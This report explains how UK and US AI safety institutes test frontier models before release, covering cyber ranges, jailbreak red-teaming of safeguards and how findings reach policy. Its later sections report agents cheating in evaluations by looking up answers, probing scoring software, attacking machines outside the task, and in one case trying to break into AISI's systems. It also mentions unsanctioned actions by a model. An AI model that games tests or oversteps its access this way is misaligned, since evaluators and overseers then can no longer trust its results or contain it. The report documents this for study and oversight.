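AISI called this an ideal that it was still working towards. On these figures, the first two tiers together take two to four weeks, so the 30 days under Executive Order 14409 would probably be too short for a model that needed the third tier. Another danger is that if the light tests miss an ability, nobody starts the tests that would have found it.

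### The harness and elicitation

By itself, a language model only produces text. To test whether it can do a long piece of work, the institute puts it in a harness, which is software that gives it tools and an environment to act in. The harness sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action. The harness carries out that action inside a sealed virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. AISI runs its tests on Inspect, its own open-source software.

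A poor harness makes a capable model look incapable. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which includes rewording prompts, adjusting the settings that control how varied the answers are, improving the tools, getting past the safeguards, and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. If they tune the harness on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score will be too high, so AISI keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for the test.

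The amount of computation matters at least as much. Testers count it in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK institute compared seven models and found that multiplying the number of tokens by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, with no plateau. An attacker with more money than the institute could therefore get further with the same model.

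AISI caps many of its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how software keeps such long runs going by condensing the agent's earlier record as it grows. Failure at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence of what would happen at 100 million, and a score is hard to interpret without the token budget.

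### Repeated attempts

A model can respond differently to the same prompt because the software usually picks each token partly at random, so testers run the same task several times. The number of runs matters a great deal when the model keeps failing.

If a model's true chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that failed all ten attempts could therefore still have a true success rate of one in four. After a hundred straight failures, the limit falls to about 3%.

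| Attempts | Highest true success rate still plausible if all fail (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 29 | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |

The last column shows the same calculation from an attacker's point of view. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a success needs only one. For this reason, institutes often report *Pass@10*, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Most tests don't simulate a real target, which might notice the failed attempts and respond.

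A handful of failures in a short testing window cannot rule out a dangerous ability. More attempts help, and they need not cost much. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt on the UK institute's hardest test network. At that rate, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 and take nine weeks if run one after another. Twenty copies running side by side could finish in a little over three days if the developer supplied enough computing capacity.

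Testers can also learn more from each attempt by giving partial credit. A model that always fails a 32-step attack at step 30 is closer to success than one that stops at step 3, though neither completes it. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that it says keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

Running more attempts does not correct a faulty set-up. If a broken tool makes the task impossible, the model will fail all of its attempts, whether it makes ten or a hundred. The 3% limit also applies only to one version of a model in one harness with one budget.

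### Comparing with people and earlier models

A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what a specialist would get, so institutes give the same tasks to people. They have to decide how much the participants should already know, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to keep them motivated. Poorly motivated participants would score lower, making the model look more capable by comparison.

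Good human baselines are expensive to collect. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AISI reported that it had timed experts on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few people had done those.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones is quicker and serves a different purpose, which is to estimate how much danger its release would add. If it does no better than a model the public has used for months, its release probably adds little danger of the kind tested. But a harness tuned for one developer's model may work badly with another's. Old tasks also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that every current frontier model had fully solved AISI's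 basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026.

### Reading the transcripts and telling the developer

Each long agent run produces a transcript of the model's visible reasoning, its commands and their results. Testers read samples of these transcripts to find out why an attempt failed, because the score is the same whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or ran into a broken tool. They also check that successes are genuine, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Reading everything by hand is impractical when one attempt can use 100 million tokens, so AISI has built software that helps staff decide which passages to examine.

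The testers then correct what they can, write up the results and send them to the developer. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic received the findings before the model's public release, and the published version came out four weeks after the release.

### What testers measure in each area

AISI tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in two main ways. Shorter tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Longer tests take place on cyber ranges, where the agent must combine many skills to get through a whole simulated network.

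Chemistry and biology are harder to test, because a correct written answer does not show that an experiment would succeed. Testers begin with question sets on subjects such as planning and correcting laboratory work. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model can guess or rule out the wrong options. Open questions reveal more, and AISI has another model grade the answers against an expert's marking guide, after checking that model's grades against human ones. Testers then compare the results with those of PhD-level scientists who answered the same questions.

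An *uplift study* comes closest to measuring what governments want to know. Researchers give one group of people a model and let a comparison group use existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well both do on a harmless task. The difference is the uplift. If 12 of 20 people succeed with the model and 8 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. A convincing study needs more people, and probably takes longer than a pre-deployment window allows. The results can also be sensitive, and AISI withheld all its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

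Tests of autonomous work measure how much a model can do without a person stepping in. Some involve ordinary software engineering or improving another AI model. AISI's RepliBench covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers.

AISI also calculates a *time horizon* for its short cyber tasks. It estimates how long each task would take an expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year, and the next two models it reported on were well above even that trend. Time horizons are clearly rising, but the exact rate is doubtful because there are so few long tasks.

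### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autumn 2024

The UK institute had tested one unreleased frontier model by early 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, which does not name the model. The US and UK institutes' joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much better documented. They tested the model before its release on 22 October 2024 and published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November, along with a long technical report. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that both institutes had the model before release.

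US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe four stages in their technical report. Staff first ran trial versions on practice tasks and read the results by hand. They then fixed the prompts and environments, ran the full set, and finally reviewed everything and wrote it up. A few bugs remained until the last stage. A Python tool was timing out, for instance, and some agents had found the right flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. The UK testers repaired the tool and counted those answers as correct.

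The two institutes each ran their own tests in four areas: biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both found they could routinely get past the safeguards. They compared the new model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 29 cyber tasks at the level of a technical non-expert (UK, best of 10 attempts) | 90% | 82% |
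| 14 cyber tasks at apprentice level (UK, best of 10) | 36% | 29% |
| 40 public hacking-competition challenges (US, best of 10) | 32.5% | 35% |
| 9 tasks improving a machine-learning model (US, average score) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

Several of these differences amount to very few tasks. On the apprentice tasks, 36% and 29% correspond to five tasks and four. Of the 40 American challenges, the upgraded model solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error with 40 tasks is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points is too small to show which model is better.

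The American cyber results also show that an average can mislead. The model succeeded in 26.5% of individual attempts. If every challenge had been equally hard, it should have solved about 95% of them at least once in ten attempts, but it solved only 32.5%. It solved eight challenges on every attempt, five on some attempts and 27 on none. It solved none that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

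UK testers then helped the model by hand to find out how much assistance it needed. On one hard task it consistently found two of the three weaknesses, but could not exploit the most important one even with hints. On another it failed to write a working attack even after the testers gave it the strategy and some of the code. These failures suggest that the model needed more than a small hint to succeed, which a score of zero alone would not show.

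The US institute tested the model on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public question set. The model scored well below human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about the same as them on tables. It scored slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it had software for analysing sequences, which the experts also had.

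The length of the access period is not public. The two institutes acknowledge that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions, and that ordinary users would probably find ways to get better performance from the model. They repeated the exercise for OpenAI's o1 and published a second joint report that December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### The cyber ranges of 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had struggled with apprentice-level tasks. By 2026 the UK institute needed whole simulated networks, called ranges, to challenge the best models. Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from the starting point to full control. The institute estimates that this would take an expert 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, its builders planted a route through it, and the agent begins with access to the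 network. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. AISI later described this work as pre-deployment testing.

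Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good versions, each solving the range a little under half the time, would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Cooling Tower had not been solved before, which makes the improvement more believable. This is a problem for pre-deployment testing, because developers keep training a model while others test it, and a result can be out of date before the launch.

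AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy. Its next ranges were harder, and the hardest was Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, automated software on the machines looks for attacks, and nobody planted a way in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it.

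AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the results of a test in which agents started with a computer on the network but no passwords. Their only objective was to take control of the research systems.

| Model | Result | Median time per attempt | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 completed attempts | 42.6 hours | $429 |
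| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Reversing the earlier calculation puts its true success rate on this range above 78% at 95% confidence. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

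The test conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using either model would not get the same results. No human or AI defender responded to the attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. An error in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

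That error makes the result less impressive as a complete break-in from the outside, but it does much less to explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). In only eight months, models went from solving a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts to solving a hardened one in every attempt.

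The report came out after OpenAI had released both Astra models, so whenever the individual tests were run, the public learned of the result too late for it to affect either launch.

### Kimi K3 and the testing of open models

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American bodies released their joint findings on 23 July, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They therefore had a week to test a model that the public could already use but could not yet download.

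Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only a small selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks on building attacks against known flaws in browser software, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. It never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

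On The Last Ones, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the range in one of ten attempts. One success shows that the model can finish the range, but leaves its success rate very uncertain. If two or three lucky turns had gone differently, the testers would have recorded no successes.

The American models' developers had switched off their safeguards for testing, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The ranking therefore compares what the models can do at their best, but an ordinary attacker has to choose among the public versions and might well find Kimi K3 more useful.

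Once a developer releases a model's weights, an institute can remove the safeguards and repeat the tests for as long as it likes without the developer's permission, but everyone else can remove the safeguards too. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's plan for Kimi K3: once the weights were public, it would run the larger set of tests it had used on other open models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

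Testing closed models can give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. In July, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders would have roughly half a year after a dangerous result on a closed model before a similarly capable open model is free to download.

### Why a test is not a certificate

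AISI says the science is still "too nascent" for its evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report similarly warns readers not to take its results as showing whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

Institutes are cautious partly because they can establish that a model is dangerous in some respect more firmly than they can establish that it isn't. A success proves that the model can do something under the test conditions, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that the testers had too few attempts, too small a budget or a bad harness. In April, for example, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

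Car crash tests also cover only a few situations, but buyers can reasonably rely on the ratings because engineers have decades of accident data connecting damage to a dummy with injuries to people. Nobody has comparable data connecting a score on The Last Ones with the number of companies that criminals will break into. That number also depends on how well the companies defend themselves, who gets access to the model and which safeguards are on, none of which is a property of the model alone.

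A government that wanted to certify models would first have to decide how much risk it accepts. AISI can estimate how often a model breaks into a simulated company, but it has no technical way to determine whether one success in ten is too many.

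## What happens to the findings

An institute reports its findings first to the developer, because nobody else can repair the model, then to other parts of the government, and sometimes to the public. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says this work aims to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. One weakness can therefore lead to both a repair at the company and advice for ministers, though outsiders see neither unless someone chooses to publish.

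### Who decides on a release

The developer decides what to do about the findings. An institute can recommend a repair or a delay, show the company's engineers what went wrong and run the test again, but in Britain and the United States it cannot block a release. If the company still disagrees, the institute can go to officials who do have legal powers. The US centre can reach them easily because experts from other departments already take part in some of its tests. An institute could also publish its findings over the company's objections, if its unpublished agreement with the company allows this.

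An institute that wants access to the same company's next model has a reason to use these options sparingly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that independent evaluation in general relies on the goodwill of a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators in their laboratories with nearly the same privileges as employees, and the paper describes existing tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

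That same month, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had published its account of the July cyber tests, in which Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment.

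Anthropic's reason for the refusal is not public. The timing suggests it could have been punishment for an awkward finding, but the pause in outside testing explains it at least as well. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations is a weaker explanation, because the UK institute was able to test Mythos 5 under the same limit. The refusal meant that the institute's findings could not change the product before launch, and the institute had no power to insist on testing it.

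### Finding a weakness and repairing it

The findings that have most visibly changed products come from testing safeguards. Testers look for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and especially for *universal* jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of harmful requests. The testers report what they find, the developer repairs the safeguard, and the testers attack the repaired version to find out whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the example in the report.

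OpenAI and Anthropic both described this kind of work on 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep going. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

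The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also further trained some of its *classifiers*, the smaller AI models that flag harmful content.

The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that can browse the web, run code and draw on a user's connected files and applications. The centre used its early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

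The centre's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they built an attack that got past the protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team with only a few days before a launch might well have reported the flaws as harmless.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers similar work by both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The testers had several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could practise on an unprotected model and then work up to one with full safeguards, and they saw the classifiers' scores for each attempt.

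| System | Tester | What the testers found | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK institute | Universal jailbreaks; settings that let harmful content through unchecked | Product settings, policy enforcement and classifier training |
| ChatGPT Agent | US centre | Two flaws that could expose a user's session and accounts | Repaired both within one business day |
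| Anthropic's early classifiers | Both | Several ways of getting harmful requests past detection | Patches and better detection |
| Anthropic's safeguard architecture | Both | A universal jailbreak that standard detection missed | Rebuilt the architecture |

The last row is probably the most valuable result. Anthropic concluded from that one jailbreak that the design was vulnerable to a whole class of similar attacks, when it could have just blocked the jailbreak.

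It is harder to establish how much safer the products became. OpenAI reports that the UK institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. Neither company published success rates for attacks before and after the repairs. The testers also knew things that attackers don't, so a criminal would have had much more trouble finding some of the weaknesses.

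NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the centre's work with "concrete security improvements". But both NIST and the UK institute refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so almost all the public evidence comes from the companies that made the fixes, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Still, the fixes are specific enough to be credible, and a company gains little by admitting that a government team could take over a customer's session.

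### When another department acts on a finding

OpenAI and Anthropic made those repairs voluntarily, but in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to make one. Researchers at Amazon, not at an institute, had found the weakness. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

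Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the export controls on how the company had responded to problems with the release.

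Outsiders have little to judge by. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not disclose the order. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said on the day of the controls that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique and is a poor guide to how the safeguards would perform against others. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

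The episode followed the usual cycle of finding, repair and retesting, except that the models were off the market in the meantime. As far as is known, the US centre's part was to check the safeguards. The power to keep the models off the market lay elsewhere in the government.

Anthropic argues that part of the problem was the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about,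 though companies that write their own scale have an interest in low scores.

### How often companies say what they changed

A few well-described repairs cannot show what usually happens, but *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined a much larger sample. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations for the paper, which the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published on 18 November 2026. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings.

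Most of those findings did not call for a response from anyone in particular, so the study picked out the *adverse* ones. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible hazard that would qualify as credible under developers' own published safety frameworks. The study identified 211 adverse findings, and 179 of them also met its further criteria for significant risk.

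A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of 1,120 |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 | 19% of 211 |
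| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |
| Significant-risk findings with a qualifying company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |

The 86% may overstate the share of dangerous findings that companies ignored, because a company that repairs a weakness and never mentions it counts as not having responded. OpenAI, for example, took one business day to repair the flaws in ChatGPT Agent but didn't describe the repair publicly until that September. Without that post, the repair would have counted as no response under the study's test. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would fall to 43%, but nobody outside the companies knows the real figure.

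The headline results also pool three very different kinds of evaluator. The UK institute met weekly with OpenAI's engineers, while an academic who publishes a weakness in a year-old model has no such meetings with the developer. The study omits findings that an institute shares only with the developer, and developers may well be most likely to repair those. So the 86% doesn't measure how often companies disregard an AI Safety Institute, and that rate is probably lower.

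Even a documented response may not work. Anthropic's 99% figure, for instance, comes from its own measurement, and the US centre has published no figure to compare it with.

Given these limits, the study concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is a strong result about accountability, though it does not show how many weaknesses remain. A hospital or bank that uses a model cannot rely on a repair it has no way of learning about. Unreported action is less likely to explain the figure for binding action, since governments usually have to announce a binding rule for anyone to follow it. The study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes.

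Developers' own documents supply only some of the missing information. *System cards*, which developers publish to describe a model's tests and safeguards, are one of the main places where the public can learn that an outsider tested the model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from the developers they were helping to assess.

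### The pause on American reports

An institute can make up for some of this by publishing its own results, as the US centre used to do. On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre would go on testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's story.

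The reported reason was national security. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. OpenAI, the best-known company under test, had called for a stronger centre the week before and showed no sign of wanting less scrutiny.

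The security argument has some merit, because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and what it does best. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But an institute can publish a score and its main limitations without revealing the method. The UK institute had done this for Mythos Preview in April, so the model's skill at hacking was already public. The risk of misuse is therefore a much better reason to withhold some details than to withhold every report.

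Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, calls the pause censorship and objects that NIST and the US centre are civilian bodies with a public mission. The executive order does nothing to replace the lost reports. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Hickok expects that companies will learn how their own models scored, but that many of the people who defend power stations and other critical infrastructure will not.

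Meanwhile, the government was seeing more models before release. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, after the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI over their releases (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

After the pause began, the centre still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In October Scale AI, rather than the centre, published the chemistry benchmark the two had built together. As a result, Americans can read their government's assessment of Chinese models that relatively few of them use, but not of the latest ChatGPT or Claude. It is not known whether officials deliberately made an exception for Chinese models. Assessing foreign systems is part of the centre's mandate, and unflattering results about a rival country's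 models cause less trouble at home.

### Who the US centre answers to

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November there was also concern about the centre's independence. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November, two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

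The centre was in a weak position to resist. The government had hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned in July, and the government has not found a permanent director since. The White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. If it did, they now report partly to Cairncross, one of the people who told the centre to stop publishing. In October, according to Reuters, the president also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

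Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work, or that someone might alter or tone down a finding to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in this area. Others see an advantage in the new arrangement, because officials close to the president may get attention and money more easily. That could help the centre, whose annual budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

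The critics are warning that tampering could happen, not reporting a known case. The centre never had a court's independence, since it already belonged to a department under a member of the president's cabinet. But outsiders would now find tampering very hard to detect. When the centre published its methods and scores, other researchers could compare them with their own, but with an informal reporting line and unpublished results, they have nothing to compare.

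### What Britain publishes

The UK institute also sits inside a government department, but it has kept publishing results on named American models, including its December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also published an account of the July incidents, which were awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI, and for the institute because its own staff had given the agents internet access.

The British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and it often publishes only after a model's launch. There is a reasonable case for both practices. A biology result could help someone choose a tool for making a weapon, and a company is more likely to share an unreleased model if the press won't report the model's weaknesses before launch.

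Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, is the parent of the Canadian institute. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.

The British report on the two Astra models does well on the first requirement, giving the number of attempts, their time and cost, and the faults in the set-up. Repeating the test would be harder. An outside laboratory would need the simulated network and a copy of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI decides who gets that version.

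## Where pre-deployment testing falls short

A test may give the wrong result even if other laboratories could repeat it exactly. A model can cheat, or behave unusually well because the task looks like a test. Testing can also harm uninvolved people, and some dangers arise before testers receive a model or after they finish with it. Evaluators encountered all of these problems in 2026.

### Models cheat

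The software that scores a capture-the-flag task checks only whether the agent submitted the right flag, so an agent that found the answer online gets the same score as one that broke into the target computer.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK institute (AISI) published on 21 July 2026, measured how often agents cheat in evaluations. It defined cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that an agent takes to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. An agent can cheat by this definition without intending to deceive anyone.

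The institute examined five models, which CyberScoop lists as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Another AI model read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged possible cheating, and staff compared the flags with cases they had found by hand. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, unprompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). The true rates are probably higher, since the monitor misses some cases.

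Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. The worst case came from a task that staff had accidentally made impossible. The agent wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

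Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating and looks up the answers to seven more, it scores 57%. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but that assurance depends on how well its staff spot cheating when they review the transcripts. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent American evaluator.

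When a model cheats on a test, evaluators have no obviously right way to correct its score. Counting the run as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the run leaves fewer attempts, probably on the hardest tasks, where shortcuts help agents most. An agent that breaks into the scoring system has also demonstrated real hacking skill, though the score was meant to measure something else.

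Asking models about their cheating afterwards is not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI could not properly check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to it.

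For now, the remedy for cheating is to combine automated monitoring with human review. This takes time from an already short access period, and AISI expects it may work less well as models improve. Training models not to cheat would be better, but only developers can do that. Evaluators first reported this kind of behaviour in frontier models more than a year before AISI's study.

### Models notice tests

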